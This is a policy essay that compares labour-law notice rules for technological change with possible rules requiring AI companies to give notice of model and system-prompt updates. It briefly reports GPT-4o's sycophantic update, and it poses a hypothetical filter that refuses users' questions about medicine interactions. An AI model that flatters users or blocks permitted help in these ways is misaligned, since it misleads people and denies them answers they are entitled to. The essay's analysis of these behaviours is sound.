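Two library disputes in Toronto in 1983 ended differently, although neither collective agreement precisely defined technological change. At the University of Toronto Library, six workers lost their jobs after software changes. Their union had some of the strongest protection in Canada, including advance notice, consultation, retraining and guaranteed employment for regular staff. Arbitrator K. A. Hinnegan accepted that technological change could be defined in several ways, but he decided that the new software did not count as technological change under this agreement.

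Peirce thought the case illustrated the unions' complaint that strong protections are of little use without a broad definition. But the union might have lost even under a broader definition, because Hinnegan also doubted that the software had significantly affected employment. The library had rescheduled work and made other changes at about the same time.

At the Metropolitan Toronto Library, management cancelled a computer project, brought in less advanced equipment and demoted a programmer. Arbitrator Pamela Picher ruled that this was a technological change. She noted that the parties would have written "technological improvement" if they had meant only improvements. Her reasoning fits AI services well, because a company can save money by moving customers to a smaller or more heavily quantized model. A rule that covered only more capable models would leave those customers without notice.

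Other arbitrators required something completely new. In 1971, a board found that Prince George Pulp and Paper had not changed its technology, although the company might have made some machines faster, larger or more powerful. In 1974, a panel in a case involving Forest Industrial Relations decided that restarting an old boiler did not count as a change in technology, even though an operating engineer who was not qualified for it lost his job.

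### Results before the labour boards

The Canada Labour Relations Board, which applied the federal Code, accepted only one application in the period Peirce studied. The Grain Workers' Union applied before Prince Rupert Grain moved to a new terminal, and the board decided the case in December 1984. The board's vice-chairman, Brian Keller, compared the move to going from "the horse and buggy age to the jet age". Workers at the old terminal marked the contents of each bin on a blackboard. Computers would run almost everything at the new terminal, which needed only about a quarter of the workforce.

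Peirce observed that most workplace changes come gradually, affect a minority of the workforce and arrive alongside other changes in how work is organised. AI services change in a similar way, where a company may adjust the prompt and the computing budget several times between new models.

Up to 1981, 11 applications to the federal board were dismissed or withdrawn, all without written reasons. The board accepted one of the 13 it received after that year. In Saskatchewan, unions brought 17 cases up to 1985 and won none, while nobody had brought a case in Manitoba. In British Columbia, four of nine cases were resolved in the unions' favour.

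British Columbia also had a broader definition. As in Blouin's reading, a change had to meet only one of the conditions. When the Eurocan pulp and paper company closed a woodmill that had made chips for its main operation, the provincial board treated the closure as a technological change in decisions of 1982 and 1983. Eurocan argued that it had closed the mill for economic reasons, but the board replied that employers make most technological changes for such reasons. The board had gone further in a 1979 case involving the Tahsis Company. It treated a clause that let workers refuse to load deep-sea barges as a form of technological-change provision, because the clause protected them from having to take on new tasks.

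These figures are too small to measure how much the definition mattered, and the laws differed in other ways. British Columbia, for example, did not let employers and unions opt out. A broad definition lets more changes pass the first test, but they can still fail later ones. In Saskatchewan, the union withdrew in five of the 17 cases, and the board rejected only one because the change was not technological. Four failed because the change affected too few people, and the board dismissed the rest for other reasons, including late applications. In 1985 the federal board accepted that computerised record-keeping at Manitoba Pool Elevators was a technological change, but the union still lost because too few employees were affected.

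### Rules that no longer depend on technology

British Columbia has since removed technology from the test, so an arbitrator no longer has to decide whether a new program is equipment. Mondaq's *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* explains that section 54 of the province's Labour Relations Code now applies to any "measure, policy, practice or change" that alters working conditions or job security for a significant number of the employees under a collective agreement.

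This breadth worried Swan, but the law limits the burden by requiring relatively little of the employer. It must give notice, meet the union and try in good faith to develop a plan for adjusting to the change. In 2024 the provincial board heard a union's complaint that Tolko Industries had acted in bad faith by insisting on a plan that would let it move workers between two sawmills. The board repeated that it reads section 54 "broadly and liberally", but dismissed the complaint because the section does not oblige an employer to agree to any plan.

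Saskatchewan has also widened its rule, and employers there must give notice of organisational as well as technological changes, according to MLT Aikins' *Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board*. In a 2019 case about Signal Industries, the province's board said that an employer may decide on a change before negotiating. Both provinces define change broadly and impose a duty on employers that still leaves the decision to them.

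The federal definition still depends on equipment or material, and no published decision seems to apply it to an AI system. A union could argue that a new model is "material of a different nature", but could not be confident of winning. Private agreements have also been slow to change. *Technological changes in the era of digitalization* (Montreuil and Foucher, 2023) examined more than 500 Canadian agreements covering office workers in healthcare and manufacturing. Employers' obligations ranged from none to strict ones, and the clauses on technological change stayed much the same between 2000 and 2020.

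An effect test can also be narrow if it measures the wrong effect. Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain network grew to three lines between 2001 and 2016, and the union asked for higher pay for control operators, whose work had become more complex. Miller Thomson's *B.C. Arbitrator decides technological advances altering job operations do not justify wage*, an account by the employer's law firm, reports that the arbitrator refused in 2021. The new technology required more training, but he considered the changes "evolutionary" because the operators' core duties remained the same. Ireland's Labour Court similarly found "normal on-going change" when staff received hand-held devices for tasks they had done manually, because they were carrying out the same function in a different way. In Australia, a long-serving systems designer at a bank claimed a redundancy payment because his role had changed significantly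 when the bank moved from its own computer systems to cloud services. Workplace Law reports that the Fair Work Commission endorsed the view that employers should encourage staff to keep their skills up to date.

None of these three disputes was about notice, and it is reasonable to require a larger change for a pay rise than for a letter giving notice. But a rule for AI updates based on "core functions" would miss many changes in how a model behaves. GPT-4o's function was to answer people's questions and talk with them both before and after its April 2025 update, but the updated model did so sycophantically.

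Canadian unions are now asking for rules specific to AI. In its *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026), the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), the country's largest union, reports that employers regularly introduce AI systems without telling workers. It wants a law requiring employers to inform and consult workers before implementing any AI system. It also wants employers to give unions information about AI every year. If the supplier rewrote a system's prompt six months after the system was introduced, workers might not find out until the yearly report, unless the law counted the new prompt as a new implementation.

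### Model weights as the new equipment

A rule for AI updates that applied only to changes in the weights would have some of the advantages Swan wanted. The weights are a file, and a company can compare two files exactly, so nobody would need to argue about whether they had changed. A customer could learn from one line in a log that the model was different.

Such a rule would also repeat the equipment test. The table compares the Canadian decisions with companies' changes to AI services. The comparisons are loose, but they show how much an equipment test can leave out.

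| Case | What the employer did | Did it count? | Similar change to an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince George Pulp and Paper, 1971 | Possibly ran some machines faster or with more power | No | A different computing budget for each reply |
| Forest Industrial Relations, 1974 | Brought an old boiler back into use | No | A return to an earlier model |
| Eurocan, 1982 and 1983 | Closed a woodmill | Yes, in British Columbia | Withdrawal of a feature |
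| University of Toronto Library, 1983 | Changed its software | No | New tools or a new document search |
| Metropolitan Toronto Library, 1983 | Moved to less advanced equipment | Yes | A smaller, cheaper model |
| Prince Rupert Grain, 1984 | Planned a move to a computerised terminal | Yes | A completely new model |
| Canada Post, 1985 | Reprogrammed its sorting machines | No | A rewritten system prompt |

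Even retraining could fall outside a rule that applied to a "new model" rather than to any change in the weights. DeepSeek's July 2026 update kept the architecture and size of the model it replaced. A company making such an update could argue, as employers did about faster machines, that it had only improved what it already had.

The Canadian Code also has a gap for hosted models, because it applies only when "an employer" introduces the equipment. Peirce found that the federal board had dismissed some early applications because someone other than the employer had made the change. Banks fall under the federal Code, but when an AI company retrains a hosted model that a bank's staff use, the bank introduces nothing and may not know about the change. A rule for model updates would therefore have to put the first duty on the AI company, which makes the change and can record it.

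### One sentence in a system prompt

Suppose an AI company sells insurers an assistant for handling claims. When a claim is missing documents, the assistant estimates the payment, marks the figure as provisional and passes it to a member of staff. The company then leaves the weights unchanged but adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant not to estimate any amount until every document has arrived. If 1,500 of an insurer's 10,000 weekly claims lack a document, those customers no longer get a provisional figure, and staff have to chase the missing documents.

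Under a rule tied to weights, the company does not have to notify the insurer. As in the phantom codes case, new instructions changed people's work while the machine stayed the same. The company could have produced the same result by retraining the model, adding a filter that stopped incomplete claims, or routing those claims to a simpler program that wrote to the customer. The insurer's staff would see no difference between these methods, but the rule would require notice only of the retraining, so a company could avoid giving notice by choosing another method.

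A rule that covered every component would catch the new sentence, along with every trivial change. Suppose the company makes 50 changes to the service that month, including correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, changing the prompt's date format and moving traffic between servers. If only the new sentence affects how the assistant deals with claims, the insurer would have to find that one change among 50 notices. Swan feared much the same for Canada Post, and his concern would be justified here.

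A rule based on effect would require notice when a change makes the assistant treat some group of claims differently. The company could run 500 stored claims, 75 of them incomplete, through the service before and after the change. If the assistant estimated a payment for 70 of the 75 incomplete claims before the change and only two after it, the company would have to give notice. Correcting the spelling mistake would leave the results about the same, apart from random variation. The test would work equally well for a new prompt, a filter, a router or retrained weights, since it compares the whole service before and after the change.

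Comparing the whole service also avoids a problem arbitrators faced. In the Reichold Chemical case of 1975, an employee lost a job after the company created a secretarial pool, reassigned duties, made a part-time worker full-time and replaced a computer terminal. The arbitration board counted only the terminal replacement as technological change, and required it to be the main cause of the job loss. An AI company that changes its prompt, filters and weights in one release would not have to work out which change mattered before deciding whether to give notice.

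Such a rule would have to consider an update's effect on the assistant's behaviour. Canadian employers must predict how a change will affect employment, which is reasonable because they run the workplace. The AI company does not run the insurer's office and may not know how many people check the estimates, but it can measure how often the assistant gives an estimate.

Woods's objection applies more strongly here than it did to the railways. Somebody has to decide which differences count, and a company that has never thought to test incomplete claims will miss this one, as OpenAI missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. An effect test also depends on the company looking for effects.

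A list of components is useful for this purpose. The rule could require the company to record and check every change to the weights, prompts, filters, routing, tools and computing budget, but to give notice only when it expects or finds a difference in behaviour. The breadth that Swan objected to would then create work inside the company, and most of the 50 changes would require only internal records and checks. In this example, the company would know it owed notice without using the 500 stored claims, because the new sentence states the intended effect.

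An AI service's behaviour can change without anyone intending it, as when server faults made Claude's answers worse in August 2025. British Columbia's section 54 would not cover such a fault, because it applies when an employer introduces a measure or intends to. Under a rule for AI services, the duty would also need to start on the day the company finds an unplanned change in behaviour.

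## How large the effect must be, and on how many people

A rule based on effect needs a threshold, because almost any change to a model affects someone slightly. Labour law has mostly defined its thresholds with words such as "significant" or "substantial", so boards and courts have had to decide whether a GPS tracker or a new seating plan met them.

### Trackers, cameras and truck keys

In the United States, a private employer whose workers have a union must give the union notice and a chance to bargain before changing their working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this duty, applies it only to changes that are "material, substantial, and significant". The same threshold applies to notice and bargaining, whereas the Canada Labour Code sets a lower threshold for notice than for bargaining.

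Shore Point Distribution, a drinks distributor, put a GPS tracker on the truck of an employee it suspected of stealing time. Law360's *Tracking Employee With GPS Didn't Violate Law, NLRB Says* reported that lawyers on the NLRB's staff advised dismissing the charge against the company. The lawyers accepted that employers must normally bargain over tracking, but thought this change was too small to require it. Foley & Lardner's *NLRB Hands Employers a Win (Seriously!)* explained that the company had long hired private investigators to watch suspected employees, so the tracker added little to an existing practice. Employer Law Report's *Wait…. What?* (2015) gave another reason, which was that nobody had shown the company used the tracker's data for discipline independently of what its investigator saw. The article considered the facts unusual and still advised employers to bargain before fitting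 trackers. The case closed after a withdrawal, and the Board itself never ruled on it.

The National Labor Relations Board reached a different result in *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024), a case about cameras. A waste haulier planned to put cameras in all 400 of its trucks, with one lens facing the driver. After an event such as hard braking, an outside reviewer would score the footage and the company would consider discipline. The union's members drove only five or six of the trucks, and a supply shortage had kept the cameras out of those. The Board still held that the company should have bargained before announcing the plan to those drivers and starting to carry it out.

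The parties had argued mainly about whether the union had given up its right to bargain by signing a contract that let management "implement changes in equipment". The Board decided that a union gives up this right only in clear and unmistakable words. Terms of service that let an AI company "improve the service" raise a similar problem, because a regulator could read them as the customer's agreement to almost any update.

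After a strike in 2006, a plumbing distributor stopped letting its drivers take their company phones and truck keys home. In *Ferguson Enterprises, Inc* (2007), the National Labor Relations Board found the phone rule too small a change to require bargaining. The only evidence came from one driver, who testified that customers sometimes called him after hours, and the majority saw no proof that losing those calls significantly affected the work. The rule on truck keys did require bargaining, because the company had given a driver a written warning for keeping a duplicate key.

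The Board's chairman, Robert Battista, followed precedent on the keys but had serious doubts about it. He thought a mild warning should not make a small change substantial. His objection makes sense for a rule about keys, but it would work badly for AI services. Suppose a company tightens a filter and also suspends any user whose messages the filter blocks three times. The suspension is part of the update's effect on people, so a measure of the update's size should include it.

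The phone ruling also depended on who had to prove the effect. The National Labor Relations Board's general counsel, who brings such cases, had to show that the change was substantial, and had only one witness. In a different case, the Board found that a new policy on phones and radios did meet the test. Users of a hosted AI model would usually have even less evidence than the drivers, while the company has the logs and both versions of the model. A threshold stated in words would therefore protect users only if the company had to show that an effect was small.

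Unions have begun to write such thresholds into contracts about AI. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain before it introduces new AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. The union won an arbitration under this clause. The clause sets a lower threshold for layoffs, the graver harm, since they need only be possible, while an effect on job duties must be material.

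### Trivial or substantial effects

Federal employees in the United States have their own labor relations agency, the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA). From the mid-1980s it required government departments to bargain over any change whose effect was more than trivial ("de minimis"). The FLRA reasoned in 1986 that other laws already kept many subjects out of federal bargaining, so it should not narrow the duty to bargain further without good reason.

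In 2019 the Departments of Education and Agriculture asked the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) for a higher threshold. *United States Department of Education and United States Department of Agriculture*, the FLRA's policy statement of September 2020, replaced the old test with one that required a "substantial impact". The majority objected that the old test made departments bargain over every decision, however small, and produced unpredictable results. It also thought it "incongruous" for the FLRA to be more lenient than the National Labor Relations Board. One member dissented, and the FLRA did not ask for public comment.

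Three unions challenged the statement in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (2022), and the D.C. Circuit threw out the new test because the FLRA had not given adequate reasons for it. The judges first noted that the FLRA's two complaints about the old test contradicted each other, because if the test had always required bargaining, its results would have been easy to predict.

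The FLRA had cited four pairs of decisions as proof of confusion, but the court found good reasons for the different outcomes. In one pair, the change found to be more than trivial was a department's move of four people, a quarter of the unit, which left one employee without access to a window. In the other decision, a department temporarily moved one woman to another building after her union suggested it. The court thought such cases merely showed how a fact-based test works.

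The FLRA also offered no evidence that people would disagree less often about "substantial" than about "trivial", and the D.C. Circuit saw no obvious reason why they would. The FLRA did not address its own 1986 argument that the narrow scope of federal bargaining justified a low threshold. The court did not decide whether the statute allows a substantial-impact test, so a better-explained version might survive review.

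The court did not discuss one argument for the higher threshold, which is that it would probably lead to fewer disputes. Small changes are usually more common than large ones, so more updates fall near a low threshold. Suppose an AI company makes 200 updates in a year, of which 60 are close to the line between trivial and noticeable and eight are close to the line between noticeable and substantial. If people disagree about half of the borderline cases, the low threshold produces 30 disputes and the high one produces four. The difference matters a great deal if each dispute could delay a release, but much less if the duty is to publish a short notice, because a company in doubt can publish one.

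In *Social Security Administration, Baltimore, Maryland and American Federation of Government Employees* (2026), the Federal Labor Relations Authority returned to the old test. In January 2020, a supervisor had sent a memo telling staff to keep their Skype status accurate in the office as well as at home. The majority called the effect trivial because most staff already did this and the software updated the status automatically. The agency had suspended a union steward partly over her Skype status, but she had also ignored calls and emails, so the majority did not treat the suspension as an effect of the new rule. Anne Wagner, who dissented in part, pointed out that nobody had been punished over Skype before the memo. She also criticised her colleagues for not saying which test they would use in future.

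All three members applied the same low threshold to the same facts and still disagreed. Their disagreement supports the court's view that people can dispute a threshold expressed in words, however high or low it is.

### Dividing by the whole workforce

In the Manitoba Pool Elevators case, the federal board had to decide what the Canada Labour Code means by a "significant number" of employees. More than half of the company's clerical group had lost their jobs, but the board measured the layoffs against the whole workforce, which the collective agreement covered. Peirce reports that the layoffs came to about 4 per cent, which the board did not consider significant.

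These figures imply that the clerical group made up less than 8 per cent of the workforce. If the effect is measured as a share of the whole workforce, a company can dismiss everyone in a small enough occupation without reaching the threshold.

The board could have read the Code differently. The Code refers to a number, not a percentage, and its mention of the collective agreement shows which employees to count without requiring that the count be compared with the total. Still, the board had some reason to consider the whole workforce, since the union could have used a favourable ruling to reopen an agreement that covered everyone. That reason is much weaker when the only duty is to tell people about the change. On the board's recommendation, the Government of Canada can settle the matter with a regulation that sets the number or how to calculate it.

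Under Saskatchewan's rule, as Peirce described it in 1987, a change in a firm with more than 30 employees had to affect at least 20 per cent of them to count. In a firm of 40 people, that meant eight. In a firm of 4,000, it meant 800, so the loss of 700 jobs would not have counted. A percentage threshold therefore lets the largest organisations affect the most people without triggering the rule. A firm may also get below a redundancy threshold by counting each workplace separately. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a 20 per cent rule would have let OpenAI make a change that affected 99 million people without notice, and even a 1 per cent rule would have exempted a change that affected 4.9 million.

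In British Columbia, the labour board and arbitrators sometimes accepted the layoff of a single worker as a large enough effect. A threshold of one person is reasonable when that person loses a job, but it would not work for an AI service with millions of users, where nearly every update makes at least one answer worse.

Any count also depends on what "affected" means. In 1977, Pacific Western Airlines let its customer service agents enter flight information directly into a new computer system, instead of sending it to dispatchers who controlled it. An arbitration board found the effect on the dispatchers "too minimal" because it did not threaten their security. Peirce objected that such decisions considered whether people kept their jobs but ignored changes to the work itself. A notice rule for AI could make the same mistake by counting only users who lost access to a model, and not those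 who kept access but got worse answers.

The FLRA's 1986 decision, which Wagner quoted in her Skype opinion, offers a better way to use numbers. The FLRA would look mainly at the nature and extent of a change's effect. It would use the number of employees affected primarily to bring more changes under the bargaining requirement, so a change too small to require bargaining when it affected a few people might require it when it affected hundreds. It would no longer consider the size of the bargaining unit. Under a similar rule for AI updates, a company could not excuse a serious effect by pointing out that few people felt it, and a slight effect could require notice if it reached millions.

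### Changes that arrive together

Some Canadian arbitrators, as in the Reichold Chemical case, also required the technology to be the primary cause of the harm. If four changes contribute equally to a layoff, none is the primary cause, so the contract's protection does not apply.

Arbitrators could sometimes separate the causes. When Canadian Newspapers laid off 24 people in 1980, an arbitrator attributed four of the layoffs to the merger of two newspapers in Victoria. A clause on technological change protected the other 20, so he ordered the company to reinstate them. That approach works when each job loss has a single cause, but at Reichold one person had lost a job because of several changes combined.

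Changes to an AI service can combine in the same way. Suppose a company puts a new prompt and a new filter into one release. With the old settings, the assistant answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. It answers 88 with either change alone but 70 with both, because the new prompt makes it repeat words that the new filter blocks. If a rule required notice when the score fell by five, and the company tested the changes separately, it would not have to tell anyone, because each change alone lowers the score by only two. The full release lowers it by 20. The changes that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025 combined in a similar way.

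An AI company has an advantage over an arbitrator because it can run the service again with any combination of old and new parts. Two parts give four combinations to test, but six give 64, so testing them all soon becomes expensive. The company needs to do this only to repair the fault. Comparing the whole service before and after the update is enough to decide whether to give notice.

### Improvements that hide losses

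Even a comparison of the whole service can mislead if the company looks only at the average. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent. The results on 100 questions might look like this.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Of 100 answers, seven are newly right and three are newly wrong after the update. The negative flip rate, the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, is therefore 3 per cent. For a customer who relied on the old version's 80 correct answers, 3.75 per cent of those answers are now wrong.

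Average accuracy does not reveal the negative flip rate, which is the share of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, this rate can be anywhere from 0 to 16 per cent. In 100 cases, the gain could come from four new successes and no new failures, or from 20 new successes and 16 new failures. A rule that required notice only when average accuracy fell would miss all of these failures.

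*Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to negative flips in an update of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, between March and November 2022. Answers to 4,470 questions were scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for sharing words with the correct answer. The average score rose by 0.038. Scores improved on 21.2 per cent of the questions and fell on 14 per cent. Some of those falls were only partial, so 14 per cent is not a strict negative flip rate. The models are long out of date, so the figures don't show how often newer ones lose correct answers.

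The losses often occurred in recognisable groups of cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues examined updates to six services and found 63 groups on which an update had made performance significantly worse. Google's image service became slightly more accurate overall between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy at recognising people in black-and-white pictures fell by 17.7 percentage points. For a newspaper that used the service to search its photograph archive, the update would have made it much worse.

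They also calculated how unevenly each update changed the results, using the standard deviation of the change across cases. In the example above, this is √(0.10 − 0.04²), or about 0.31. It would be the same if seven answers became wrong and three became right. A customer can therefore use it as a warning that an update has changed many results, but the negative flip rate is better suited to a threshold for harm.

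A language model can also produce flips without any update, because it may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gets one question in ten right only half the time, and its results on the others never change. If the company runs the same version twice, it should expect a negative flip rate of 2.5 per cent, since a quarter of those questions will be right the first time and wrong the second. A rate of 3 per cent after an update is therefore weak evidence of harm. The company should first run the old version twice and treat the negative flip rate between those runs as the normal level of variation.

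### Half of a small group

Suppose an AI service has 10 million users, of whom 100,000 ask it every week whether they can safely take two medicines together. The company adds a filter that refuses these questions when they name a strong painkiller. The filter affects half of the people who ask about medicines, and nobody else. Each of them asks two such questions a week, while the average user sends 40 requests of all kinds. One business customer, a pharmacy chain, uses the model in an app for patients in pain, and the filter affects 18,000 of the app's 20,000 users.

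| What the rule divides by | Affected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests in a week | 100,000 | 400 million | 0.025% |
| All users | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.5% |
| People who ask about medicines | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Users of the pharmacy's app | 18,000 | 20,000 | 90% |

A threshold of 1 per cent would require notice under the last two denominators but not the first two. The board in the Manitoba case would have divided by all users and found 0.5 per cent. Saskatchewan's 20 per cent threshold would have protected these patients only if the rule compared them with other people who ask about medicines.

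The share of requests affected is the worst measure of how many people have met a problem, because it makes a repeated problem look small. If an update spoils 1 per cent of answers at random, someone who sends 100 requests has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one bad answer. The share of requests is still useful to engineers looking for a fault.

A rule that measures the share of a smaller group affected also has a weakness, because the result depends on how the group is defined. A company could reduce the share from 50 per cent to perhaps 2 by counting everyone who asks about health, not just those who ask about medicines. A critic could raise it to 100 per cent by counting only people who ask about strong painkillers, and after any update someone can find a group small enough to make the change look very large.

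The rule therefore has to name the groups before the update. A regulator could list uses in which a wrong or missing answer can do serious harm, such as questions about medicines, self-harm, debt or eviction. Business customers could add their own uses by contract, which would protect the pharmacy's patients even if the regulator's list did not mention painkillers. Any list will miss some groups, so the rule would also need a threshold for the absolute number of people seriously affected. In this example, a threshold of 10,000 would require notice in every row of the table.

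The company can keep a set of test questions for each listed use and compare the old and new versions on them. If the filter blocks half of the questions about medicines, the company knows that the effect is large, even though it may not know how many people ask about medicines. It should not have to read users' conversations to find out how many do.

The size of each test set limits how low the threshold can be. If an update breaks 5 per cent of the answers for some use, a test of 200 questions will show ten failures on average. If it breaks 1 per cent, the test will show two on average, with a 13 per cent chance of showing none. A regulator who wants notice of losses that small would have to require a larger test.

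## Thresholds set by computing power and capability

Counting the computing power used to train an update is simpler than testing the update's behaviour. The company has to plan and pay for computing power in advance, but it can test behaviour only once the update exists and somebody has written the test questions. The European Union uses a count of computing power to decide when a firm that changes another company's model becomes legally responsible for the result. California and New York use a count to decide which models their laws cover, but for updates they rely on the words "substantially modified".

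### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Other firms often modify such models, for instance by training them further on legal documents. The Act's preamble accepts that a modification can create a new model, but the Act does not specify when the modifying firm becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm becomes a provider only if its modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

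If the original training took 3×10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP. A firm that trains the model further with 10²⁴ FLOP reaches a tenth of the threshold, so it would not normally become a provider. The Commission could still treat it as one, because the threshold is only indicative and each case needs its own assessment.

Developers do not always publish how much computing power they used. If the firm does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of either 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, or 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission generally regards a model that produces language as general-purpose.

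| Original training (FLOP) | Threshold if the firm knows the figure | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁴, without systemic risk | 1.7×10²⁴ | 3.3×10²² |
| 3×10²⁵, with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶, with systemic risk | 3.3×10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁴ |

The substitute is stricter in all three examples. A firm that trains the model in the middle row for a further 5×10²⁴ FLOP becomes a provider only if it doesn't know the original figure, so two firms could make the same change and have different duties.

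The Commission chose a share of the original training compute rather than a fixed amount to treat large and small models equally. Engineers often estimate training compute as 6 × the number of parameters (weights) × the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 3×10²⁵ FLOP. If a firm trains the same model further in the same way, the number of parameters cancels out, so the one-third threshold is a third of the original number of tokens, or about 4.2 trillion here.

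Few firms train on anything like that much text. The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that firms modifying a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A firm that becomes a provider this way must document only its own changes and training data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

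### Later versions from the same developer

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. When a company trains its own model further, before or after release, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, because the model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to it afterwards. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, describes the result of such work as "never a new model". Under this reading, OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o would not have created a new model even if it had used half the original computing power.

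The Commission read "model" so broadly partly because developers repeatedly distil, quantize and merge models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The broad reading also keeps the developer's duties in force throughout the model's lifecycle. The developer must keep its technical documentation up to date and, if the model carries systemic risk, assess that risk continuously.

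A duty to keep documents up to date has no threshold, but it gives users little information. The developer supplies one set of documents to the EU's AI Office on request and another to firms that build the model into their own products. Ordinary users would not receive either set. According to the Commission's FAQ, the set for these firms covers the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. An update that made a model more flattering might change only the entry on training data.

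The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has had the power to fine providers.

### What reopens a risk assessment under the EU Code

For models with systemic risk, a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. Under its rules on updates, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, companies that sign the Code run light, often automated tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves. These rules do not depend on a fixed amount of computing power. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training, a stage of development, wider user access or a new tool. Worrying results can lead to a deeper assessment.

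A company must carry out a full assessment before it first puts the model on the market. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must repeat the assessment and revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined".

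If a company considers a model's risk acceptable partly because the model cannot run code, later adding a tool for running code removes one of the company's reasons. The update needs a new assessment even though the weights are the same, because the test under the Code is whether the company's argument for the model still holds after the change. The Code's examples of grounds for a new assessment include further post-training, new tools and more computing power for each reply, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. Serious incidents, near misses and better testing methods can also be grounds for a new assessment.

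The broad list partly avoids the problem of separating a model from the system around it. Sun and colleagues warn that when this boundary is unclear, it is hard to tell whether a modification has changed the model or the system. The Code applies only to models, but it treats variants with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model, so a company cannot avoid reassessment simply by showing that it did not change the weights.

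If a company deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the assessment and revise the report before releasing the change. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a full risk process "ahead of a significant update". If the company discovers an unexpected problem, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to revise the report. It must give the AI Office access to the revised version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report.

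A company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. An earlier draft of the Code used the term "safely derived" for a similar idea. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used that term as a heading in a template for company safety frameworks.

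For a model to count as similarly safe, the Future of Life Institute's text of the Code sets three conditions for each systemic risk:

- The company does not foresee a materially different way in which the harm could occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
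- There is no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, and no other reasonable ground, that points to a material increase in the risk.

Suppose the reference model scored 62 on a test of general ability and 40 on a test of biological knowledge. A new version that scored 61 and 40 would satisfy the second condition. One that scored 61 and 55 would probably fail it, even though its general score had fallen.

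The Code also limits the gradual baseline drift that could have let ten updates of "deepseek-chat" pass unnoticed. A reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, so a later version that skipped parts of it because it resembled the reference should not be able to serve as the next reference. As an exception, models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment if the company knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable.

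The Code's rules are the most detailed of those compared here, but they do not set a threshold for a "material" change or require notice to users. The report must include the system prompt, a description of the versions on the market and a dated changelog. This information would help many customers, but the company gives the report to the AI Office.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

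California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The National Law Review lists this duty among those already in force. New York copied the phrase. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law.

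The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires each large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that explains how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Neither the Act nor California's law defines "substantially modified".

A company therefore writes its own threshold, which the state can enforce. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. It would be hard to sue a developer for ignoring a vague test. A developer could also relax a precise test later, but it would have to justify any material change to the framework and publish it within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially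 modified models, but they do not have to publish a framework explaining how they identify such models.

Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company trained a model with 9.5×10²⁵ operations and then used another 10²⁵ to improve it. The total of 1.05×10²⁶ would make it a frontier model, even though the further run used only about a tenth as many operations as the original training, well below Europe's one-third threshold. Once a model exceeds 10²⁶, however, the count no longer helps to identify important updates.

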